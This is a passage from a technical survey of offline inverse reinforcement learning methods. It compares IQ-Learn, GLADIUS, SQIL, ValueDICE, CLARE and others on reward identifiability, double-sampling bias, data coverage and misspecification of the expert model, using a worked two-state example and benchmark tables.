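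The penalised solution implies a normalisation. Adding a constant to c adds a constant to every reward, so least squares makes the expert's average reward over the log exactly zero. It also imposes a condition on each state. In A, for example, the total reward the expert earns must equal 0.9 times the total it earned on the steps that led there. We have no reason to expect a taxi driver's preferences to satisfy these conditions.

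The condition also depends on how often the expert visits each state. If the process always started in B, the same policy would have a different occupancy measure, and the reward for moving from B would be −0.40 instead of −0.56. Using an anchor action instead gives the same reward wherever the process starts.

A stronger penalty also changes the policy. At α = 1, the fitted policy waits with probability 0.74 in A and 0.48 in B, and the four rewards are 0.27, −0.47, −0.20 and −0.40. These match the formula for the recovered reward. For example, the learner waits in A 13 per cent less often than the expert, and 2 × 0.13 is about 0.27. A strong enough penalty would reduce every reward to zero and make the policy choose both actions with equal probability in each state.

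A low temperature weakens the penalty. In units of the expert's noise, a temperature of 0.01 with α = 1 is equivalent to a temperature of 1 with α = 100. The fitted probabilities are then within 0.001 of the expert's, so the large-α solution is a good approximation of what the algorithm returns at that setting, at least when the log is large.

The fitted policy is still useful, since the two-step methods can turn it into a reward under any credible anchor. A preference for small rewards may happen to suit a task whose true rewards are small and regular. Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the recovered and true rewards for a simulated hopping robot, but the likelihood can't explain all of that agreement.

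### Letting a linear solver choose

The first method to combine inverse reinforcement learning with Q-learning was published a year before IQ-Learn. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, start from a cloned policy and compute the rewards in each state from a set of linear equations. They define

η(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ max Q(s',a')

which is the log-probability of an action minus the discounted value of what follows. The equations require r(s,a) − η(s,a) to be the same for every action in a state. In a problem with an end, the algorithm solves the final states first and works backwards. Otherwise, it repeats the calculation until the values settle.

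Kalweit and colleagues write that this recovers the true reward in closed form if the expert follows their model. But their appendix shows that the system for n actions has rank n − 1, so it has infinitely many solutions in every state. They suggest picking one with a standard least-squares solver. Such solvers usually return the solution with the smallest sum of squares, in which the rewards in each state add up to zero. This imposes the plain-average normalisation from the previous section as an unstated assumption. In the version that learns from samples, the solution depends on the starting values and the order of the updates.

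The method also uses a hard maximum for future values, although it assumes that the expert's choices follow a softmax. With rewards that add up to zero in each state, the hard maximum gives ±0.38 in A and ±0.31 in B in the two-state example, while soft values gave ±0.59 and ±0.10.

Its main advantage is speed. On a grid of 1,024 squares, the version with known transitions took under two minutes, while maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning took eight hours. The faster method's policy was also much closer to optimal under the true reward. However, this comparison tests only the policy, which can be correct whichever of the possible reward functions the method recovers.

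To learn from logs, Kalweit and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks, one of which is a behavioural clone. They trained this version on simulated motorway driving and added a keep-right rule that the demonstrator had not followed. The resulting policy obeyed the rule throughout the tests and lost little speed.

### Rewards fixed in advance

A learner can also use a fixed reward instead of searching for one. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives every demonstrated transition a reward of 1 and every transition from the learner's own trials a reward of 0, then runs soft Q-learning on equal amounts of each. These rewards give the learner an incentive both to copy the expert and to return to states seen in the demonstrations after a mistake.

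This method's loss is closely related to IQ-Learn's. On the demonstrations, soft Q-learning with a reward of 1 minimises the average of (r − 1)², where r is the reward that Q implies. Expanding the square gives r² − 2r + 1. The average of r is the cloning log-likelihood plus a term that depends on the starting state's value, so the expansion contains the cloning loss and the penalty on squared rewards. Reddy and colleagues derive this connection to cloning and trace the penalised form of cloning to Piot, Geist and Pietquin, who in 2014 penalised the absolute size of the implied reward.

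SQIL needs the learner's own trials. If we ran it on the two-state log alone, all four state-action pairs would have a reward of 1, because all four appear in the log. The soft-optimal policy would then choose each action with equal probability in both states. It would not reproduce even the expert's preference for waiting in A, which we can recover by counting the expert's actions there.

When the learner runs its own trials, the effective reward for copying the expert falls from 1 towards one half as learning proceeds, because the learner's increasingly expert-like transitions are labelled 0. Reddy and colleagues stop training when the loss reaches its minimum and find that the decline does no harm. Garg and colleagues object that the method has no fixed solution to converge to. The rewards of 1 and 0 only label the source of the data and contain no estimate of what the expert wants.

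IQ-Learn itself moves in this direction when it can interact with the environment. For continuous control, Garg and colleagues found that training was more stable if they penalised rewards on the learner's transitions as well as the expert's. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, show that this version amounts to fitting fixed rewards. With equal weights and a penalty constant of 1, the targets are +1 for the expert's transitions and −1 for the learner's. For a given policy, the best reward is

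r(s,a) = (ρE(s,a) − ρ(s,a)) / (ρE(s,a) + ρ(s,a))

It always lies between −1 and 1, which prevents the Q-values from growing without bound. The penalty constant sets the scale of the rewards, so the scale is also a design choice.

Al-Hafez and colleagues go further and train Q towards a single value on all expert data, the discounted total from earning +1 at every step forever, which is 10 when γ = 0.9. They do this because the Bellman equation only loosely constrains the scale of Q when demonstrations never end, as in walking or running. The change improved imitation considerably, but they acknowledge that it departs from the original objective. It also makes the method worse at recovering rewards, because the expert's common and rare actions now have the same target.

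### When imitation succeeds, the reward can vanish

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, had already used the step that removes the learner's occupancy measure from IQ-Learn's objective. Their method, ValueDICE, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. A standard formula expresses this divergence through a function x(s,a), but evaluating the formula requires samples from the learner's policy. They therefore substitute

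x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s',a')]

where a' is the learner's next action and ν plays the role of a Q-function. The learner's average of x then reduces to (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the start, leaving

log E_ρE[exp(ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s',a')])] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

ValueDICE minimises this objective over ν and maximises it over the policy. Both averages can come from a fixed log, so the method can run offline.

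At the optimum, x is log(ρ/ρE) plus a constant, and its negative is the reward that the learner maximises. The objective has no entropy bonus to stop the learner from matching the expert exactly. When the learner does match the expert, ρ = ρE and the implied reward is the same for every state-action pair, so it gives no information about the expert. Kang makes a similar point about adversarial imitation, where a classifier that can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert outputs one half everywhere.

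The objective also takes the logarithm of an average, so gradients from small batches are biased, although Kostrikov and colleagues found that they worked well enough. Garg and colleagues remove this bias by writing the same divergence in another form. They also criticise the adversarial policy update, which may fail to converge.

### States where the episode ends

Step 3 of the IQ-Learn algorithm sets the value of a terminal state to zero. This assumption fills in one of the missing numbers and can have a large effect. If a walking robot earns −1 at every step, it does better to fall over at once and receive a value of zero than to keep walking. If it earns +1, it gets more reward by delaying the finish, as in the robot tasks of Watson and colleagues.

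Al-Hafez and colleagues instead treat a terminal state as one that keeps earning its reward forever. Its value is +1/(1 − γ) when the expert reaches it and −1/(1 − γ) when the learner does, or +10 and −10 with γ = 0.9. They tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a green area without entering a red one. Entering the red area ended the episode, and the expert never did so. With IQ-Learn's terminal value of zero, the learner was not deterred enough and often failed to reach the goal. With the corrected values, it succeeded.

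*RAPID* (2025), a drone planner, uses LS-IQ partly for this reason, since fast flights often end at a goal or in a collision. But the correction relies on a label for whether the expert or the learner reached the terminal state. It helps the learner avoid endings that the expert avoided, without measuring how bad the expert thought they were.

In some problems, the only decision is when to stop. *DO-IQS* (Kuchko, 2025) applies offline inverse Q-learning to such problems, for example deciding when to shut down a machine before it fails. In each state the expert either continues and receives a reward g(s), or stops and receives a final reward G(s). Nothing follows a stop, so Q(s, stop) = G(s). Setting the terminal value to zero causes no problem because G(s) can include the full value of stopping.

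The rewards are still not unique. If G were known in every state, stopping would be an anchor action and would determine the other rewards. Kuchko instead tries to recover the set of states in which the expert stops, which is unique. These are the states where Q(s, stop) is at least Q(s, continue), or equivalently where the probability of stopping is at least one half. Behavioural cloning also estimates this probability.

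Examples of stopping are scarce in these problems, because each recorded run contains at most one stop among many decisions to continue. Kuchko adds artificial stops close to the real ones and gives them less weight the further away they are. The full method, DO-IQS, also learns a model of the transitions and includes a running total of past rewards in the state. In simulations, it improved noticeably on the simpler variants when the expert's decisions depended on that total, and only marginally when they didn't. DO-IQS did so poorly on records of jet-engine failures that Kuchko left out the results, although the simpler variants with artificial stops did well on real maintenance data. All of these tests score the stopping decisions, so they can't show whether the method recovered g and G.

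## Estimators that enforce the Bellman equation

IQ-Learn penalises large rewards to choose among those that fit the demonstrations. A researcher who knows the reward of an anchor action can instead add a loss term that penalises Q-functions for violating the soft Bellman equation at that action. When transitions are random, the obvious way to compute this penalty from logged data gives the wrong answer.

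### Double-sampling bias

Take a recorded transition (s, a, s') whose reward r(s,a) is known, and define its one-sample error as

δ = r(s,a) + γ V(s') − Q(s,a)

Averaged over the possible next states, δ is the Bellman error, the amount by which Q violates the soft Bellman equation at (s, a). A single transition therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error. A loss needs the square, however, and the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance. Only V(s') varies once s and a are fixed, so

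E[δ²] = (r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − Q(s,a))² + γ² Var(V(s'))

As Kang points out, the second term depends on Q, so it affects which Q-function has the smallest loss. Minimising the average of δ² favours Q-functions that give similar values to all the states an action might lead to.

The transitions in the two-state example have been deterministic so far. Suppose instead that waiting leads to A or B with equal probability, whichever state the expert waits in. Moving still always works, waiting still earns nothing, and the expert still waits with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. The next table compares the exact solution of the anchor equations with the soft values that minimise the average δ² over the recorded waits, two-thirds of which now happen in A. Both columns use the expert's true action probabilities.

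| | Exact solution | Smallest average δ² |
|---|---|---|
| V(A) | 4.35 | 4.09 |
| V(B) | 4.82 | 4.33 |
| r(A, move) | −1.60 | −1.42 |
| r(B, move) | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Average δ² | 0.045 | 0.023 |

The exact solution has no Bellman error, so its loss of 0.045 comes entirely from the variance term. The values in the second column give a lower loss because the gap between V(A) and V(B) shrinks from 0.47 to 0.25. The smaller gap also changes the sign of the reward for moving from B.

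A longer log doesn't help, because it only brings the average of δ² closer to its expectation, which includes the variance term. Two independent next states for the same state-action pair would remove the bias, since the product of their two one-sample errors averages to the squared Bellman error. This is called double sampling. Kang's claim that offline data never contain two such next states is too strong for a small problem like this one, where the log contains thousands of waits in A and we can average V(s') over them. With continuous states, though, the same pair will hardly ever occur twice.

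If transitions are deterministic, V(s') has only one possible value, its variance is zero, and δ is the Bellman error itself.

The fitted Q-evaluation in GenPQR avoids the bias differently, by holding the next-state values fixed while it fits a new Q-function in each round, so their variance can't influence the fit. But the rounds may not converge. For the closely related problem of estimating V from anchor transitions, Kang shows that even linear approximations can diverge when the logged states don't follow the long-run distribution that the anchor action would produce.

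### GLADIUS

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, propose a method called GLADIUS that minimises a Bellman error directly and corrects the bias. With unlimited data, its objective is to find the Q-function that minimises

E[−log π_Q(a|s) + 1{a = a₀} (r(s,a₀) + γ E[V(s')] − Q(s,a₀))²]

Here π_Q is the softmax policy of Q, a₀ is the anchor action, and 1{a = a₀} is 1 for transitions with the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The first term, the behavioural cloning loss, fixes the differences between Q-values within each state, and the second term fixes their level.

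With unlimited data, the expert's soft Q-function minimises both terms at once, so there is no trade-off between them. Kang and colleagues prove that this minimiser is unique in the states the expert visits, provided that the anchor's reward is correct. In the original two-state example, this approach gives the same answer as the two-step methods.

GLADIUS is also similar to IQ-Learn. If transitions are deterministic and the anchor action earns zero reward, the second term in GLADIUS is the squared reward that Q implies for that action. IQ-Learn applies the same penalty to every recorded action, which expresses a general preference for small rewards. GLADIUS applies it only to the anchor action, to enforce the specific assumption that this action earns zero.

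To correct the bias, GLADIUS uses the fact that the variance of V(s') is the smallest mean squared error with which any function of s and a can predict it. A second network, ζ(s,a), learns to make that prediction, and the algorithm subtracts its squared error:

δ² − γ² (V(s') − ζ(s,a))²

When ζ(s,a) equals E[V(s')], this averages to the squared Bellman error. For the exact solution in the table above, the correction subtracts 0.045 and leaves zero. Training alternates between the two networks:

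1. Draw two batches of transitions from the log.
2. Hold Q fixed and take a gradient step on ζ to reduce the average of (V(s') − ζ(s,a))².
3. Hold ζ fixed and take a gradient step on Q to reduce the cloning loss plus, for anchor transitions, the corrected squared error.
4. Repeat until training ends, then compute r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ ζ(s,a).

Step 2 uses all the actions because step 4 needs the expected next value for each of them. Predicting this value directly makes a dynamics model unnecessary, and predicting the average of one number is much easier than predicting the whole distribution of next states. With deterministic transitions, the algorithm uses V(s') instead of ζ.

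The correction works only if ζ is estimated well. If ζ predicts badly, its squared error is larger than the variance and the algorithm subtracts too much. If ζ memorises the recorded values of V(s'), its error is zero, so the algorithm subtracts nothing and the bias returns.

### The convergence guarantee

The GLADIUS loss isn't convex, so gradient descent could get stuck away from the minimum. Kang and colleagues rule this out by showing that the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared gradient to be at least some fixed multiple of the loss's height above its minimum. The gradient can therefore be zero only at a minimum. The sum of two losses that satisfy the inequality doesn't always satisfy it, but this sum does because the cloning loss controls the differences between Q-values within a state and the anchor term controls their overall level.

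The result requires that the Q-network can represent the expert's Q-function. For each network, small changes to the weights must also be able to change its output at each recorded point independently of the others. Linear models with enough independent features meet this second condition, and very wide neural networks meet it with high probability as long as their weights stay close to their starting values. Finally, the step size must shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps taken, and a small excess loss must imply a small error in Q.

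Under these conditions, the root-mean-square error of Q over the expert's visits has two parts. One shrinks like N^(−1/2), where N is the number of transitions, and the other shrinks at best like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of gradient steps. Halving both parts therefore takes four times as many transitions and at least sixteen times as many gradient steps.

The condition on the outputs can conflict with the bias correction. If no state-action pair occurs twice, a ζ network that can adjust its output at every recorded pair can also memorise every V(s'). For continuous states, it would be better to limit the size of ζ or check its predictions on held-out transitions than to keep widening the network as the theory suggests.

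### Tests on simulated bus engines

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem with 20 mileage levels and a discount factor of 0.95. Keeping an engine costs 1 per level of mileage, and the mileage rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 levels with equal probability. Replacing it costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. Each trajectory lasts 100 periods, and the Q-network has two hidden layers of ten units.

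Two competing methods, Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm and an offline maximum-likelihood method described below, received the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. The table shows the average percentage error of the recovered reward, weighted by how often the expert visits each state-action pair.

| Trajectories | Rust | Maximum likelihood | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
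|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 114.13 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 112.98 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 119.18 | 46.45 |

GLADIUS beats methods that are given far more information about the problem. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the expert replacing engines early, which concentrates both the data and the error measure on low mileages, where the network fits well. The anchor, which gives GLADIUS the reward for replacement, also helps. Rust's method has to estimate that reward, and replacements make up 43 per cent of the state-action pairs counted for the run with 1,000 trajectories.

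At high mileages the ranking reverses, and Rust's method is more accurate than GLADIUS. The true reward for keeping an engine at mileage level 10 is −10. With 50 trajectories, GLADIUS estimated it as −13.68, while Rust's method, helped by the linear formula, estimated −9.65. No expert in the sample kept an engine that long.

The benchmark hardly tests the bias correction because a replacement always resets the mileage to 1, so the anchor's next state is certain and there is no variance to subtract. The ζ network matters here mainly in the final step, where it supplies the expected next value after keeping an engine.

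IQ-Learn's error of over 100 per cent is worse than that of a reward of zero everywhere, and extra data don't reduce it. IQ-Learn computes its reward from the Bellman equation, so its Q and reward satisfy the equation by construction, as Kang acknowledges in a later lecture note. This contradicts Kang and colleagues' explanation of the error, which is that the method doesn't guarantee that the Bellman equation holds. A better explanation is that IQ-Learn never learns what a replacement costs, so its penalty selects a reward other than the true one from those that fit the demonstrations. A fairer test would have given the cloned policy and IQ-Learn's the same anchor and converted both into rewards.

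A harder version adds irrelevant variables to the state, each drawn at random every period. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS's error was 1.24 per cent with two such variables, 2.51 with five, 6.07 with 20 and 11.35 with 100, when there are about 10^130 possible states. The errors for SAmQ, a method that groups similar states, were 1.79 per cent with two variables and 2.77 with five. These results show that the network can learn to ignore noise, but they are weaker evidence of how it performs when many variables affect the reward or the transitions.

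### Offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues took a different route in 2023. Their method searches over rewards, and it computes the soft Q-function of each candidate inside a learned model of the environment. Kang describes three steps:

1. Fit a model of the transitions to the log.
2. Solve a soft reinforcement learning problem in that model under the current reward, with a penalty that discourages the policy from relying on poorly covered states and actions.
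3. Adjust the reward's parameters to make the expert's recorded actions more probable under the resulting policy, and return to step 2.

This method is Rust's nested procedure with a learned simulator and a penalty. Errors in the transition model carry over into the estimated reward. Kang considers the penalty the only substantial new element and notes that other methods, including GLADIUS, could adopt it.

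The penalty also affects what the recovered reward means. *BiCQL-ML* describes a version in which the policy maximises r(s,a) + U(s,a) plus entropy, where U penalises uncertain state-action pairs. The expert's choices can then constrain only the sum of r and U. If the expert often takes an action with high model uncertainty, the recovered reward for that action has to be higher to offset the penalty.

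The level of V in each state has to come from an assumption about the form of the reward. Kang and colleagues note that the proof of global convergence covers only linear rewards. The low errors in the bus table came from a version that was given the correct linear form of the reward and the true transition probabilities, so they don't show how well the method works with a learned model.

### BiCQL-ML

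BiCQL-ML keeps the alternation between a reward and a Q-function but drops both the dynamics model and the explicit policy. Its first step fits Q to the current reward by minimising the squared error

(Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − γ V(s'))²

plus α times the penalty from Conservative Q-Learning, log Σ exp Q(s,a') − Q(s,a), where the sum runs over all actions a'. A separate, slowly updated copy of the network supplies V(s'), so each fit treats it as fixed, much as GenPQR does. The penalty is the behavioural cloning loss once more.

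The second step should choose the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable. With Q held fixed, however, the reward does not affect those probabilities, so the gradient is zero. *BiCQL-ML* therefore trains the reward network to predict Q(s,a) − γ V(s'). The paper calls this target a soft advantage, but it is the inverse soft Bellman operator.

These updates don't determine a unique reward. If the softmax of Q is the expert's policy and r is the reward Q implies, the Bellman error is zero and the cloning loss is at its minimum, so neither update changes anything. In the two-state example, every reward that fits the expert's policy is a fixed point, including log π and the reward with waiting as the anchor.

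The paper's convergence theorem gives a unique answer because it assumes that each full round brings any two candidate rewards closer together. This assumption fails if the reward network can represent two of the fixed points, and the result then depends on the starting weights. The optimality proof also requires all the actions an expert takes in a state to share the highest Q-value. Under the softmax formula, this is possible only if the expert chooses among them uniformly at random.

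The experiments used four simulated robots, with one or ten expert trajectories for each. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML earned higher returns than behavioural cloning and two adversarial or distribution-matching methods on three robots, while ValueDICE did slightly better on the fourth. With ten, ValueDICE closed much of the gap. But the evaluation trained a new policy on the learned reward by trial and error in the simulator, an advantage the cloned policy didn't have. The returns also measure only the policy's performance, not how closely the learned reward matches the true one.

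### How much data the reward needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out how many demonstrations are needed to learn a reward once some assumption has made it identifiable. They consider problems with a fixed number of steps and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. Their learner can also solve the decision problem for any candidate reward, so it needs to know the environment or have a simulator.

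For the max-min problem behind IQ-Learn, without its penalty, the squared error in the weights provably shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. This error counts mistakes more heavily when they affect behaviour more. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the expert's trajectories approaches its minimum for the given features at the same rate. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only like 1/√n, so reducing the bound tenfold took a hundred times as many demonstrations, rather than ten times as many.

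When transitions are deterministic, the expert fits the model and the temperature is 1, the expected squared error is close to d/n for large n. With ten features (d) and 1,000 trajectories (n), it would be about 0.01. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on this order of magnitude in that setting. GLADIUS's rate of N^(−1/2) describes the error before squaring, so it is consistent with this result, although N counts transitions rather than trajectories and the assumptions are different.

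The upper bound doesn't require the expert to visit every state. It does require features that already make the weights identifiable.

With unlimited data, maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions and solving the max-min problem give the same reward. In a finite log with random transitions, the two objectives differ by a sum of terms of the form V(s') − E[V(s')], which measure how much better or worse the expert's next state was than expected. GLADIUS has to remove the variance of the same quantity. These differences average out in the long run, but in a finite log they can make the likelihood non-convex, while the max-min problem stays convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect the likelihood to make better use of the data, so it remains open whether any method can be both data-efficient and practical to compute.

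Behavioural cloning achieves the same d/n rate when d features describe the expert's log-probabilities directly. Inverse reinforcement learning needs fewer demonstrations only when the reward is simpler than the policy, for example when a few penalties produce complicated routes through a city.

### Requirements of each method

The table covers the methods discussed so far that return a reward estimate. "Nested loop" means solving for or refitting a Q-function each time the reward changes.

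| Method | Anchor or other normalisation | Dynamics model | Nested loop | Discrete actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of a cloned policy | None; sets every soft value to zero | No | No | No |
| Rust's nested fixed point | Constant replacement cost and a cost formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hotz–Miller | Anchor | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepPQR | Anchor | No | No | Yes, or at least a repeated anchor action |
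| GenPQR | Anchor or a known average reward | No | No | No |
| Deep inverse Q-learning | None stated; the solver chooses | No, in the version for logs | No | Yes |
| IQ-Learn | None; the penalty chooses | No | No | No, but continuous actions need a policy network |
| GLADIUS | Anchor | No | No | Yes |
| Offline maximum likelihood | Restricted form of reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| BiCQL-ML | None; depends on the starting weights | No | Yes | In its formulas, though its tests used continuous actions |
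| Max-min with linear features | Features that rule out shaping | Yes, or a simulator | Yes | No |

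## What a fixed dataset and an imperfect expert leave out

A better optimiser can't fix any of these methods if the log lacks the states they need, or if the expert doesn't choose the way the softmax formula assumes. The policy can match the recorded choices well despite either problem.

### Next states where the expert never acted

The inverse soft Bellman operator requires V(s') for every recorded next state, and V(s') depends on what the expert would do there. If each recording of the two-state expert stops as soon as the expert leaves A, the log contains moves from A to B but no choices in B. With waiting as the anchor, the reward for moving from A is 0.62 − 0.9 V(B), where V(B) = −10 log π(wait|B). The cloned network still outputs a probability of waiting in B, but no data constrain it.

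| Network's probability of waiting in B | V(B) | Recovered r(A, move) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.93 | −5.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

All three networks have the same cloning loss, so missing coverage usually shows up as a reward that changes when the researcher retrains with another random seed or architecture, even though the fit stays the same. The researcher can also check for missing coverage by counting the recorded next states that resemble no state in which the expert acted.

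### Rewards that a log can certify

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) work out what a learner can still guarantee about the reward when the dataset has gaps. They assume the expert never makes mistakes. Many rewards then fit the expert's behaviour, so they look for the whole set of feasible rewards instead of choosing one. Earlier work called a reward feasible if it made the expert's policy optimal in every state. An offline learner can't check that in states the expert never reached, so Lazzati and colleagues require only that no other policy gets more total reward than the expert's from the starting states.

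Even the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations depends on where untried actions lead, which the log may not show. A learner can instead estimate two sets that bracket it. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under every transition model consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one. Provably, no tighter bracket can be learned from the same data.

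Their algorithm PIRLO uses the bracket to check a candidate reward. For each action, it computes the highest and lowest values possible under any transition model that is still plausible. PIRLO accepts the reward if, in every state the expert visits, the lowest value of the expert's action is at least as high as the highest value of each alternative. It rejects the reward if the highest value of the expert's action is below the lowest value of some alternative. Otherwise, the reward remains undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this check on highway driving data.

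The undecided group can include the true reward. For example, an expert in a two-state problem always waits in A and always moves from B to A. The true reward is 2 for waiting in A, −1 for moving from B and 0 for the other two actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting in A forever is worth 20, so moving from B is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. Waiting once in B before moving is worth only 0.9 × 17 = 15.3, so the expert is right to move. But the log contains no waits in B, so it can't rule out that waiting there leads to A. If it did, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the expert's choice would be a mistake.

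This problem arises whenever the only data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. An untried action might lead to the same place as the expert's action, in which case the expert's choice is optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as high. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in the inner set must therefore give the expert's action the highest immediate reward in each visited state (ties aside). Such a reward can't describe an expert who accepts a lower reward now for a higher one later. The inner set is never empty, because it always contains the reward that assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to everything else, but that reward only restates the policy.

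The remedy is a second log from someone who tries other actions. That person needn't be skilled at the task, since the extra log only has to record where the actions lead. In the example, a single recorded wait in B would settle the question if we knew the transitions were deterministic. Lazzati and colleagues show that the number of expert trajectories required doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, because seeing this kind of expert once in each state is enough. The second log must grow with the inverse square of the permitted error.

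### Conservative rewards in CLARE

In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) also add a second, lower-quality log, but they want one usable reward instead of a set of rewards. They worry that a reward network will give high values to states far from the data and mislead any policy trained on its rewards.

CLARE first fits an ensemble of neural networks to the transitions in both logs and uses their predicted uncertainty as a measure of model error. It then alternates between improving a policy by soft reinforcement learning inside the learned model and updating the reward. The reward update raises the reward on recorded data and lowers it on state-action pairs the policy visits in the model, so pairs far from the data tend to end up with low rewards.

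The conservative part is the weighting of the recorded data. CLARE removes the weight of any expert pair whose model error is above a threshold and spreads that weight evenly over all the reliable pairs in both logs. The justification is a bound on how much less the learned policy earns than the expert. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gap in average reward per step is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × (average model error where the policy goes) + 2 × (distance from the recorded expert behaviour) + 2 × (sampling error in that record)

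where all three quantities are total variation distances. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 18. Minimising the bound then means avoiding any pair whose model error exceeds the smallest error by more than 2/18, or about 0.11, even if the expert went there.

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots, with 10,000 recorded transitions for each. When half the data came from an expert and half from a random policy, CLARE's policy for a two-legged walker scored 2,874, against 257 for IQ-Learn. With expert data alone, IQ-Learn did better on the hopping robot, scoring 2,854 to CLARE's 2,605. Adding non-expert data seems to matter most when the expert dataset is small relative to the problem.

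The resulting reward is a poor measure of what the expert wants. Its values reflect both the expert's preferences and the learner's uncertainty, as with the penalties inside maximum-likelihood methods, so a low value may mean only that the model was unreliable there. The reweighting can also reward reliable transitions from the random policy. When Yue and colleagues trained a new policy in the real simulator, learning was steadier with CLARE's reward than with the true one, which they attribute to its built-in conservatism. CLARE's reward is therefore a good training signal, but the result also suggests that it differs from the true reward.

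### Experts who almost never deviate

A recording may end before a very consistent softmax expert has tried every action. Suppose the two-state expert moves from A on average once in 1,000 visits. A recording of 1,000 visits has a 37 per cent chance of containing no moves from A, in which case the estimated log-probability of moving is minus infinity. In 5,000 visits we would expect five moves, but the standard error of log π(move|A), whose true value is −6.91, would still be 0.45, compared with 0.0004 for log π(wait|A).

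The error bound for GenPQR in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* multiplies the policy-estimation error by √(2/p), where p is a lower limit on the probability that either the expert or the clone gives to any action. The factor is 3.2 for p = 0.2 and 45 for p = 0.001. Since the policy-estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, keeping this part of the bound the same would take about 200 times as much data at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.2.

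Clipping small probabilities keeps the estimates from growing without bound, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, which also requires the expert's true probabilities to stay above p. The mean squared error can stay low despite large errors on rare actions, since an error of 0.45 on an action the expert takes once in 1,000 visits adds only 0.0002 to it.

Choosing a common action as the anchor limits how far the error spreads. If waiting is the anchor in the example, V(A) depends only on the well-estimated log π(wait|A), and the error of 0.45 stays in the reward for moving from A. If moving is the anchor, the error enters V(A) and spreads to the other rewards. When the expert never takes an action, the researcher can report an upper limit on its probability instead of an estimate. With no moves in 1,000 visits, the probability of moving is below 0.003 at 95 per cent confidence, and its logarithm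 is below −5.8.

Oddly, a slightly clumsier expert would be easier to learn from, as long as the mistakes followed the softmax formula.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

We can't confirm from the recorded demonstrations that experts follow the softmax model. Under that model, a reward of log π produces any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, so even a perfect fit is no evidence for the model.

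The recovered rewards can depend heavily on the assumed model of the expert. Suppose the two-state expert applies the softmax formula to hard Q-values instead of soft ones. If waiting earns nothing, both states have a hard value of zero, and the rewards for moving are −1.39 in A and 0 in B. The soft model gave −5.62 and 4.23 from the same log and anchor.

A small change in the expert's behaviour makes the two models lead to opposite plans. If the expert waited in B 55 per cent of the time, the hard model's estimate of the reward for moving from B would be −0.20, and the best plan from B would be to stay. The soft model's estimate would be 3.17, and the best plan would be to leave at once.

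In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determine which errors in the assumed model of the expert are harmless. They consider a learner that has unlimited data but assumes one model of the expert when the data come from another. The error is harmless if the learner always infers a reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

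| Assumed expert | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of hard Q-values | Any expert who tries every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| Softmax of soft Q-values | A wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | A wrong temperature |
| Never makes mistakes | None | None; even a correct model doesn't determine the ranking |

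The hard model tolerates more mistakes by the expert because it only requires the expert's most frequent action to be the best one. Under the soft model, an action can be frequent because it leaves a noisy expert with good options later, even though a noise-free planner would avoid it. The soft model has better mathematical properties, and most of the methods described so far rely on it, but they tolerate fewer mistakes as a result.

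None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner assumes the wrong transitions or the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and they expected a slightly wrong value to do little harm. Their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proves that two rewards that fit the expert equally well under one discount factor can disagree as much as possible under another, however close the two factors are. This happens because nothing limits the size of the soft values. An anchor limits them, so a small error in the discount factor then causes only a limited error in the reward.

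Real people depart from all three models. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people are sensitive to risk and discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them more impatient about short delays than long ones. Some researchers have built such habits into the model of the expert. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

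### Preferences and irrationality

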